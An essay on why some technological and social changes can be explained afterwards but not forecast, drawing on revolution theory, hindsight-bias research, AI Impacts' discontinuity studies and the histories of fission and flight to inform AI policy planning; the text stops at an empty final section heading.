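# Planning for AI changes that can be explained afterwards but not forecast beforehand

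## Why some changes can be explained but not forecast

Some changes in technology and society have causes that anyone can explain afterwards, even though nobody could have forecast the timing or form of the change with useful confidence. Political revolutions are the standard example, and philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have argued for decades about why they surprise people. This kind of "unforecastable change" matters to the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and the governments that regulate them. Both have to settle safeguards, laws and budgets before they know what the next systems will do, and some of the changes that matter most to those decisions may be unforecastable.

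The public reaction to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, is a small example of a change that was easier to explain than to forecast. Millions of people tried it within weeks, and politicians who had ignored warnings about advanced AI began to discuss them. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists this reaction among the things its author failed to foresee, though it looked obvious afterwards. The author felt that a little more effort would have been enough to predict it, but wondered whether that feeling was mistaken.

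A past change can look obvious for two reasons. The outcome may have revealed information nobody had before, which makes the change easier to explain than to forecast, and the explanation may be sound. Or people looking back may be overestimating how predictable the outcome was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. Their explanation is then suspect, because they would have explained a different outcome just as smoothly.

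### Explanation without prediction

For much of the twentieth century, the leading philosophical account of explanation implied that any event that could be explained could also have been predicted. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from a general law and the conditions that held beforehand, a scheme summarized in TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy*. Anyone who has the law and the conditions before the event can use the same deduction to predict it, so explanation and prediction differ only in when the deduction is made. It was natural to want both from the same laws. Hempel's 1965 essay *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* opens by naming the wish to foresee and control changes as one of two motives behind science.

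Michael Scriven attacked this view in 1959, in a *Science* article on explanation and prediction in evolutionary theory. His best-known example is paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, most of whom never get it. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by pointing to the old infection. But if the same doctor had examined the patient years earlier and known about the infection, the right prediction would have been that paresis would not develop. Scriven thought evolutionary biologists were in a similar position. They can explain why animals that could swim survived a flood, but they could not have predicted the flood.

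Hempel answered that syphilis does not explain the paresis. It is only a necessary condition, just as buying a ticket is necessary for winning a lottery but does not explain why a particular person won. This is a fair point about the word "explain", but whatever one calls the doctor's statement, it is true and informative, and it was never enough for a forecast. Many accounts of historical change have the same form. The historian names a condition without which the change would not have happened, and the reader assumes that the condition made the change likely.

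An outcome that cannot be forecast can sometimes still be prevented by removing a condition it requires. The doctor cannot tell which syphilis patients will develop paresis, but knows whom to watch and knows that curing the syphilis in time prevents paresis in all of them.

Karl Popper had another reason for doubting forecasts of changes that depend on new knowledge. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history, so far as it depends on that growth. The argument depends most on the second premise. To predict a discovery in full detail, a person would have to know it already, and then it would not lie in the future. Popper believed he could prove this premise for any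 predictor, including a calculating machine or a society of predictors working together, because none of them can obtain today the results that it will reach only tomorrow.

Popper's argument rules out fewer forecasts than it first seems to. He allowed for conditional predictions, such as an economist's prediction of what will follow if certain conditions hold. His argument also applies much more to the content of discoveries than to their pace. A person can reasonably forecast that next year's AI models will score higher on some test without knowing which method will produce the improvement. Popper's argument doesn't settle how accurate such forecasts have been, so that has to be checked against the record.

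### Small causes and hidden preferences

A change can also defeat forecasters when nobody discovers anything. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied situations in which people decide whether to join something after seeing how many others have joined. His running example is a riot, though he meant the model to cover strikes, voting, migration and the spread of inventions too. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he or she joins in. (In AI policy the same word means the level of a measurement at which a company or government has promised to act. Granovetter's thresholds belong to people.)

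In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one person.

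Let F(r) be the number of people whose threshold is r or lower. In general, if r people are rioting at one moment, F(r) people will be rioting at the next, so the riot stops growing at the first r where F(r) = r. In the original crowd, F(r) is r + 1 until everyone has joined. After the substitution, F(1) is 1, so the riot stops at one person.

Granovetter also tested thresholds that followed a bell curve, in case the result depended on their being perfectly evenly spread. He kept the average threshold at 25 in a crowd of 100 and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely people differ. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. An observer who knew the crowd's average threshold exactly and its spread almost exactly could still predict about six rioters when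 nearly everyone would riot.

Chance in who turns up has a similar effect. Suppose a city's population has the even spread of thresholds and each crowd is a random hundred of its residents. The probability that a crowd contains nobody with threshold 0 is 0.37, in which case nobody riots. The probability that it contains one such person and nobody with threshold 1 is 0.14, in which case only that person riots. So about half the crowds from this city produce at most one rioter, while others drawn from the same population may produce a large riot. A researcher comparing quiet cities with riotous ones may therefore be looking for a difference in their populations that does not exist.

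Much of this fragility comes from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) relaxed that assumption in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. In their simulations, a person well below his or her threshold will probably stay out, a person well above it will probably join, and a person right at it is equally likely to do either. At one of the two noise levels they used, people departed from their exact thresholds about 3 percent of the time on average, which was enough to remove most of the unpredictability. Somebody usually joins a little early and closes the gap, so the outcome follows the strength of feeling in the crowd more closely than in Granovetter's version. The same noise could also set off a crowd that had too few people willing to start. Macy and Evtushenko call this effect spontaneous instigation and offer it as a possible explanation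 of surprises such as the Arab Spring.

Their result weakens the claim that collective outcomes are unpredictable in principle. However, it helps forecasters only if they know roughly how the thresholds are distributed. Even then, if the start of a change depends on somebody's chance act, no one could predict its date.

In politics, people have good reason to keep that distribution hidden. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a theory of revolution on this point. Each citizen has a private preference x, running from 0 (wholly for the government) to 1 (wholly for the opposition), and must take one side or the other in public. Two considerations decide which. The first is the reward or punishment that comes with a side, which improves as more people take it. The second is the discomfort of pretending. With S for the share of people expected to back the opposition, a citizen sides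 with it when

A(S) + N(x) > B(1 − S) + N(1 − x),

where A and B are the social rewards of joining the opposition and the government, and N is the satisfaction of speaking honestly, which grows as the public position comes closer to the private one. The citizen's hopes for the country do not appear in the formula, since one person's choice has almost no effect on who governs. As S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, and people with milder and milder objections to the government change sides.

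While few people openly oppose a government, even those who detest it support it in public, which Kuran calls preference falsification. Each citizen knows only their own opinion and perhaps those of a few friends. The government therefore looks secure to its police, foreign diplomats and its enemies, though a small shock might be enough to bring it down.

The Russian and Iranian revolutions fit this explanation, since both surprised people who had excellent information and everything to lose by misjudging. Speaking in Switzerland a few weeks before the Russian revolution of February 1917, Lenin said he expected his generation to die before the upheaval came. Three days before the dynasty fell, the British ambassador reported some disorders, "but nothing serious". In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a study by the US Central Intelligence Agency described his position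 as very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini privately doubted that the Shah would fall, and as late as December 1978 his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the theory to Eastern Europe in 1989. People there had hidden their dislike of communist rule, which misled everyone, including themselves, about the chance of a successful uprising. Once some people lost their fear, the number of protesters grew explosively. The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig grew from a few thousand people in September to about 70,000 on October 9, and to several times that by the end of the month. The Czech playwright Václav Havel was president by the end of December. He told the US Congress in February 1990 that when the police arrested him on October 27, 1989, he did not know whether it was for two days or two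 years.

A weakness of the theory is that hidden preferences are hard to measure before people reveal them. Some evidence did exist, because Communist governments ran opinion surveys and guarded the results. *Now out of Never* quotes a Czechoslovak bulletin for pollsters that reminded readers its contents were not meant "even for your friends and acquaintances". A few officials could therefore have known more than the public about how weak support had become. Concealment is part of what makes such a change impossible to forecast. Anonymous surveys or protected channels for dissent can reduce it, though nothing can reduce the uncertainty about who will act first.

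Kuran concluded that revolutions would keep surprising the world, and in 1995 he published an article titled *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*. In the same issue of the *American Journal of Sociology*, Randall Collins argued the opposite, citing his own use of a theory of geopolitical strain to predict the decline of the Soviet Union years before it happened. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Collins predicted a direction over decades. His prediction would have been of little use to someone deciding in the summer of 1989 whether to leave East Germany.

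Kuran makes the point about conditions and triggers more plainly in a later interview with Yascha Mounk, *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*. Tens of people had burned themselves in protest without bringing crowds into the streets before a Tunisian street vendor's self-immolation started the Arab Spring. The grievances that historians cite to explain Iran's 1979 revolution were also present in many countries that had no revolution. Like syphilis in Scriven's paresis example, repression and inequality can help explain the outcome afterwards, but their presence is not enough to forecast it.

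### How much of the obviousness is illusion

A revolution also changes the evidence about itself. Hidden grievances come into the open, and a historian can use them to construct an explanation that fits almost any theory. People who joined late find it prudent to say they had always opposed the old order. Later observers therefore have some real information that was missing before, along with some that is false, and Kuran concluded that they will overestimate how ready for revolt the country had been.

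In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff measured how much knowing an outcome distorts judgment. He gave people a short passage about a little-known event, in one case the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage left four outcomes open: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Fischhoff told one group nothing about how the war had ended, and told each of four other groups that a different outcome was the true one. He then asked everyone to judge from the passage how likely each outcome had been.

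All the readers had read the same facts. Those who were not told an outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory the figures were 21 and 38 percent, and for a stalemate with a peace settlement they were 12 and 27 percent. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and most of the shift remained. People did not notice how knowing the outcome had changed their judgment, so they could not correct for it.

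Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth tested how accurately people remember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When they later asked the students to recall those estimates, most remembered giving higher chances than they actually had to events they now believed had happened.

Hindsight bias has held up across studies, though the effect is moderate. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies by Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which means that the typical person who knows an outcome gives it a higher probability than do about 65 percent of people who don't know it. Many of these studies used short texts or quiz questions with nothing at stake, so the figure may be a poor guide to how generals or company directors look back on their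 own decisions.

Hindsight bias of this size cannot by itself make a revolution that nobody expected look inevitable. In early 1990, at Kuran's request, a German polling institute asked East Germans whether a year earlier they had expected such a peaceful revolution. Five percent said yes, 18 percent said yes but not so fast, and 76 percent said that it had surprised them completely. Three-quarters reported surprise even though hindsight bias pushes people towards claiming foresight, so the surprise was real. Most of the later sense of inevitability probably comes from what the revolution revealed.

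A change may also have been foreseeable even though most people missed it. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* describes one that its author also failed to expect, which was that companies would routinely connect their AI models to the internet. Earlier debates had focused on whether a dangerous system could break out of an isolated computer. A commenter replied that Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had discussed in 2015 the financial incentive to deploy ever more capable systems, and that Sotala had returned to it in a 2018 book chapter. Another reader answered that he had bought the book and never noticed the chapter.

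One correct passage in an old book does not show that a change could have been forecast. Other authors made different predictions at the time, and a reader in 2015 needed a reason to believe the correct one over the rest. The fair test, as Fischhoff's design suggests, is to collect the probabilities that people wrote down before the event, including those from people who turned out to be wrong.

Nassim Nicholas Taleb combined both sources of obviousness in one definition in *The Black Swan* (2007). A black swan is an event that lies outside regular expectations, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact, and people invent explanations afterwards that make it seem predictable. Taleb adds that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer: a turkey's slaughter surprises the turkey but not the butcher. Similarly, the staff of an AI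 company may see a change coming that a ministry cannot. The definition otherwise fits AI less well, because people have discussed very capable AI for decades and its arrival would hardly lie outside all expectation. But they have not known when it would arrive, what form it would take or how the public would respond.

### What a planner does not know

Those gaps have different causes, and any one of them alone can make a plan fail. The Tunisian police, or anyone watching a crowd in a square, can describe the event and even prepare for it, but they can't know *when* it will start because that depends on small causes nobody can observe. In Popper's case, the planner expects discoveries but cannot describe *what* they will be, so a rule that names today's methods may miss the method that turns out to matter.

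Not knowing *how people will react* is easier to overlook, because the forecaster may have the technical part right. The LessWrong author also made this error about Covid-19, predicting a larger difference between countries with and without lockdowns than appeared. He or she had forgotten that people who read about crowded hospitals stay at home without orders. The forecast described what the essay calls an incongruent world, where hospitals and restaurants are full at the same time. One commenter called this habit "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to imagine that people will walk into a visible danger without responding. The essay suggests writing out a future in detail, as a story with people in it, and looking for places where they don't behave as real people would. This method will catch some mistakes, but it could not have shown anyone in 1988 how many East Germans were ready to march.

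Where several of these gaps occur together, ordinary risk analysis lacks most of the inputs it needs. An insurer can price fire insurance because past fires give it frequencies and everyone agrees what a burnt house costs. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, writing for the RAND research institute in 2003, used the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model that connects actions to results, the probabilities to put into it, or the value to place on the outcomes. Disagreement alone meets this definition, so a government as a whole is deeply uncertain if two of its ministries have confident but conflicting forecasts of AI progress.

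Waiting for the uncertainty to clear makes a technology harder to control, as David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can control a technology easily, but they don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, industries, habits and investments have grown up around it, and control has become slow and expensive. One of his examples is the motor car. An early British royal commission thought its most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to remove this dilemma, so he advised decision makers to prefer choices whose errors they can discover quickly and correct cheaply.

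The dilemma is more severe when a technology becomes entrenched quickly. The LessWrong essay describes one way this happens in AI. Companies release useful tools for profit and connect them to the internet, release becomes the default, and safety tests come later and differ between companies. When one of those tests gives a warning, there are no arrangements for turning it into an industry-wide slowdown, and the companies already have products and customers to protect.

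## What past technological surprises looked like beforehand

Earlier technologies give planners some idea of how much warning to expect before the next change. Their histories are easy to misread because historians know which experiments turned out to matter and can leave out the rest. It is safer to go through a case date by date and ask what people knew, what the leading experts said, and what an attentive outsider could have measured.

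### Measuring how abrupt a change was

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, spent several years collecting cases in which a technology seemed to leap ahead, to learn whether AI might do the same. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) uses "discontinuity" to mean abrupt progress far above what people would have expected from the earlier trend.

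AI Impacts measured the size of a discontinuity in years, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The researchers calculated how long progress at the earlier rate would have taken to get from the previous record to the new one, then subtracted the time that had actually passed. They reported jumps of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred years large. They called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to count as a real departure from it.

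The first transatlantic telegraph cable shows how this works. Until 1858 messages crossed the Atlantic by ship. The fastest crossings averaged 10.98 knots in 1841 and 14.15 knots in 1856, so the record had been rising by about 0.2113 knots a year. The cable could deliver a message of 140 characters at an effective speed of 454.8 knots, which is the distance divided by the time the message took. The gain was therefore about 440.6 knots, and

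440.6 knots ÷ 0.2113 knots per year ≈ 2,085 years.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* gives this figure. Subtracting the roughly two years since the last steamship record hardly changes it.

Other choices change the size of the jump a great deal. The calculation assumes that ships gained the same number of knots every year. If they gained the same percentage instead, the same speeds give a jump of about 200 years. The length of the message also matters, and AI Impacts admits that it chose 140 characters somewhat arbitrarily. The cable took about 16 hours to carry a 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, calculated that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The British government did use the cable to cancel the sailing of two regiments from Canada, but a newspaper waiting for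 a full report would have gained nothing. The cable failed within weeks, and there was no lasting one until 1866. When AI Impacts looked at telecommunications as a whole from 1840 to 2015, multiplying the capacity of each link by its length, it found no jump of ten years or more.

The project covered 38 trends by its final count, though Grace's post opens with 37. Ten events caused a large, robust jump in at least one trend.

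| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 8,500 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a human-made object | 227 |
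| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

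Another five events caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years. A further 48 departed from the best-guess trend by ten years or more, but those trends were too short, sparse or noisy for the departures to be remarkable.

A jump in the table may still have been predictable. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly that of a fast ocean liner. Aeroplanes then improved much faster than ships, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic nonstop. When one did in 1919, the record for crossing speed jumped by all the speed that aeroplanes had gained in the meantime. The 1957 missile caused a similar jump because a ballistic missile must travel extremely fast to reach across an ocean. Grace thinks that a person watching rocket speeds catch up with aircraft speeds could plausibly have predicted that jump. The Atlantic crossing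 record alone would have shown nothing unusual beforehand.

The Great Eastern, the Paris Gun and the George Washington Bridge depended largely on somebody's decision to build them. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's ship stood on the bank of the Thames for years before it floated, so anyone could see how large it would be. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, was inaccurate and carried a small payload, and Grace suggests that such a weapon may have been feasible for some time before anybody wanted one. Forecasters need to watch budgets and building sites to anticipate changes like these, because technical trends give little indication of who will decide to spend the money.

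### Nuclear fission, 1933 to 1945

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good evidence for this. The year before, two physicists in his laboratory had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them, but nearly all the protons missed, and the apparatus used far more energy than the nuclei released.

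Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from Germany to London, read about the speech in a newspaper. By his own account, he thought of a way around the objection while crossing a street. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, carry no electric charge, so they can enter a nucleus easily. If some element gave off two neutrons for every one it absorbed, the reaction would spread by itself. Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned it to the British navy to keep it secret. But he did not know of any element that behaved this way, so an outsider who took him seriously still had nothing to measure.

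In 1934, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium. They almost certainly split it, but they believed they had made new elements heavier than uranium. The German chemist Ida Noddack pointed out in print that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces. Physicists knew of no process that could do this, and nobody followed up her suggestion. Fermi received the Nobel Prize in December 1938, partly for the supposed new elements.

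Later that month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium among the products. A barium atom is little more than half as heavy as a uranium atom. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out within days that the uranium nucleus had split, and that each split released tens of millions of times more energy than an atom releases in a chemical explosion.

From January 1939, the quantity to watch was the average number of neutrons released per fission. If it was well above one, a chain reaction was possible in principle. Szilard recalled that early that year Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10 percent. By the end of April, groups in Paris and New York had measured two or more neutrons per fission, and the Paris group had published its result over Szilard's objections.

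The next unknown was how much material a bomb would need. Niels Bohr realised that slow neutrons mostly split uranium-235, which makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. He doubted that anyone could separate enough of it without turning a whole country into a factory. The letter that Albert Einstein signed to President Roosevelt in August 1939 described a bomb that might destroy a port but might be too heavy for an aeroplane. In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, by then in Birmingham, calculated that a little over a pound of pure uranium-235 might be enough. The true figure is tens of kilograms, but their estimate led the British government to set up a committee. It reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and that the material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943.

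Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on December 2, 1942. By then physicists in Britain and America had stopped publishing on the subject, and the best measurements were available only to people inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. Those people could forecast with increasing ease when a bomb would be ready. On December 30, 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote that the first uranium bomb should be ready about August 1, 1945. An American aircraft dropped it on Hiroshima on August 6.

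Korzekwa (2022) recounts in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that before the atomic bomb test in July 1945, even members of the Manhattan Project gave widely different estimates of how powerful the explosion would be, and some expected the device to fail. Germany's leading nuclear physicists, then in British custody, at first refused to believe the news of Hiroshima.

People disagree about whether nuclear weapons were an abrupt change. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from half the strength of TNT by weight to twice its strength, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. The cost of explosive power changed much less. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, and that TNT itself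 cost about $10,500 per ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the casing and everything else in a conventional bomb, but it shows no sign of a leap in cost-effectiveness.

Those who call the atomic bomb abrupt consider the cost comparison irrelevant. They argue that the world changed because a single aircraft could destroy a city, and that this could be learned beforehand by comparing the masses of atomic nuclei, which show how much energy fission would release. Others see a build-up, because about 90 percent of the Manhattan Project's money went on building factories and producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and the bombs could not be made until the plants had produced enough of these materials.

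From 1939, nuclear physics showed how much more powerful explosives could become, and from about 1943, the output of the plants making fissile material showed when the change would come. A military planner would naturally have consulted the trend in conventional explosives, which showed neither. There was also no decades-long rise in spending for the planner to notice. According to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, most physicists did not think nuclear weapons were possible a few years before they were used, and the United States tried to build them almost as soon as it realised they were feasible.

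### Powered flight

Wilbur Wright admitted in 1908 that, after a disappointing season with gliders in 1901, he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. In the winter after that remark, they had tested about 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel, and their 1902 glider steered so well that the main things missing were an engine and propellers. In little more than a year, the forecast of some of the best-informed people in the field had fallen from fifty years to about one.

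Before the Wright brothers flew, most outsiders were watching Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, who had government money and a famous name. After his aircraft fell into the Potomac in October 1903, *The New York Times* suggested that a working machine might take one million to ten million years. The Wrights flew 24 miles in October 1905, but *Scientific American* doubted their reports a few months later, and most of the world believed them only when Wilbur flew in front of crowds in France in August 1908.

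### Why nobody rings the alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used both histories in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the whole range of mental work people do. Yudkowsky was replying to the suggestion that research on making AGI safe could wait until AGI was visibly close.

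Yudkowsky began with an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Seventy-five percent of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with only 10 percent of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it. He suggests that each person looks at the others for a sign of alarm while trying to appear calm, so all of them see calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

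In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there would be many signs of AGI approaching but no clear warning that everyone would accept. He reasoned that if Wilbur Wright and Enrico Fermi could not foresee their own inventions two or three years ahead, people further from the work had no chance. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows, but most experts estimate it from what they know themselves and how hard the work feels with present tools. Rutherford made the mistake of judging by present tools in 1933, when splitting atoms was slow and laborious, but later physicists did not have to use his methods.

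Yudkowsky also described asking a panel of prominent AI researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered an answer. He took this as evidence that their confidence about the longer term was not based on a working model of progress. He concluded that no later event would remove the doubt, and MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reprinted his advice: "You can either act despite that, or not act."

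His examples don't show how often experts are surprised. He picked two famous surprises and accepted that many people who said a technology was decades away were right. The fission case fits his argument less well after 1938 than before. News of Hahn's barium result reached American physicists in January 1939, and laboratories repeated the experiment within days. By the end of the year, officials in Germany, France, Britain and the United States had taken some interest in uranium. The discovery came close to being an alarm, at least for physicists. The public reaction to ChatGPT later had a similar effect on politicians.

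Later events support him better. Roosevelt's advisers set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, and its first grant for experiments was $6,000. The large American effort began more than two years later. The physicists had recognised the signal, but the government could not determine from it how much to spend or what to do first.

### Signals and noise

Governments can also fail to act even when they hold a great deal of secret information. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND research institute, showed this in her 1962 study of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. In one from September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of warships in five areas of the harbour. This looks like a plan for bombing to a reader who knows what happened.

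In the autumn of 1941, Tokyo's request for information about ships in Pearl Harbor was one message among thousands, and Tokyo was asking about ships in other ports too. Wohlstetter, in *Pearl Harbor*, describes the evidence of the coming attack as scattered among several agencies. Some of it was lost among signals that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, some was delayed by bureaucracy, and secrecy rules kept some from the people who needed it. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* adds that other intelligence pointed to the Panama Canal and the Philippines. Earlier false alarms had made officers less alert, and American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

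Wohlstetter called the misleading or irrelevant material "noise". A true signal stands out from it only after the event, when the historian knows which messages to collect. Her finding covers both the hindsight bias of later readers and the real difficulty the analysts of 1941 had in selecting the relevant messages. Anyone who had used the September message to argue that Pearl Harbor was the target would have needed a reason to discount the evidence for other targets.

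More data makes this problem worse if most of the new data is noise. A planner can reduce the problem by deciding beforehand which few observations would distinguish one possibility from another, but this only helps with possibilities the planner has thought of. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that the danger lay in "a poverty of expectations", meaning a habit of preparing for familiar dangers instead of likely ones.

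A warning also has to lead to the right action. On November 27, 1941, Washington sent its commanders in the Pacific an explicit war warning. The army in Hawaii thought the danger was sabotage and parked its aircraft close together so guards could protect them, which made them easier to bomb. In a passage of the foreword quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Schelling lists other ingredients of surprise, such as procrastination and contingencies that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. Another, which also applies to Yudkowsky's students in the smoke, is that people fail to act boldly until they are certain the decisive moment has come, "which is usually too late".

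### How often to expect a jump

AI Impacts found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32 percent. This is too high to use as a general rate, because the group went looking for jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions from colleagues, social media and people hoping for a reward, then investigated those that looked promising and had usable data. So AI Impacts calls its result a loose upper bound.

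To avoid choosing technologies because they had jumped, the forecasting researcher Nuño Sempere took 50 from Wikipedia's list of the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. He judged that progress had jumped at some point in 19 of them, might have in 13 and probably had not in 18. He called 12 of the 19 jumps big. He then guessed that a third of those 12 would pass the stricter test that AI Impacts used, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8 percent. AI Impacts had already measured eight of his technologies and found large, robust jumps in three, which gives his guess a little support.

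The lower rate rests on quick judgments, mostly from reading Wikipedia articles, and Sempere warned that his interest in jumps might have led him to see too many. He also thought that AI Impacts had excluded some real jumps, such as the fall in book prices after the invention of printing, because it lacked data. A reasonable starting estimate is that about one technology in ten makes a leap of this size during its history. Sempere put the yearly chance at about 1 percent for a technology that will jump at some point, and about 0.1 percent for a technology taken at random. For AI, he raised the lifetime chance to 30 percent and the yearly chance to 2 percent, but said that he had no principled way of doing so.

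For planning, what happens after a jump may matter more than how often jumps occur. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the AI Impacts trends, and in 14 of those, at least one sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 ceramic and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace describes the overall pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, people who have just seen a jump should expect more fast progress and shouldn't assume that the old trend will resume from a higher level.

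A smooth trend is limited reassurance, because a modest gain can accompany a large change in what researchers do next. The study's two AI measures were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest. Neither contained a jump of ten years' progress, yet when a program called AlexNet won the image-recognition contest in 2012, its victory persuaded much of the field to switch to neural networks. People who don't follow a technology's progress are even more likely to be surprised. Steamships had improved gradually for decades, but most people in Japan first encountered them when an American squadron arrived in 1853.

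### How much warning the cases gave

How much warning people had depended mostly on what kind of obstacle remained. Informed people had years of warning when a known device still had to reach a certain range, size or quantity. Rocket engineers could watch missile ranges grow from the German V-2 of 1944 to the intercontinental missile of 1957. Physicists had six and a half years between the discovery of fission and Hiroshima. General Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, could predict the month of the first bomb seven months ahead because by then he was mainly waiting for uranium.

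When progress depended on a discovery that had not yet been made, experts had almost no basis for a forecast. Physicists had understood their theory to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 a ceramic superconducted at roughly that temperature, and the next year another did so above 90 degrees. Nobody had warning of the first result, which gave those who noticed it about a year's warning of the second. This surprise did little harm because turning the ceramics into useful products took much longer.

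That delay is common, and it often gives people a warning that they did not get from forecasts. Korzekwa found that the first version of a new technology usually has little practical value. The telegraph cable that lasted came eight years after the one that failed, and the first aeroplane to cross the Atlantic without stopping crash-landed in Ireland. He gives even odds that at least one of the patterns he describes is mostly wrong, and he names the atomic bomb as the clearest exception to this one. Its builders had to work quickly and in secret with extremely scarce material, so they solved the practical problems before they tested anything. As a result, only weeks passed between the first test and the first use in war (Park, 2023, *How Have Nuclear Weapons Evolved Since Oppenheimer and the Trinity Test?*). If AI followed the same patterns, Korzekwa writes, major new capabilities would appear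 first in systems that work poorly, though an effort costing billions of dollars could produce a first version that is already dangerous. He thinks AI is unlikely to follow these patterns and offers them only as a starting point for comparison.

Secrecy determines who benefits from whatever warning exists. Harry Truman was vice-president of the United States while the plants were producing material for the first atomic bomb, but he learned what they were for only after Roosevelt died in April 1945. At the start of 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, had searched a library's foreign journals for responses to his own discovery about uranium. He found that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission altogether, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

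## Sorting what can be forecast about AI from what cannot

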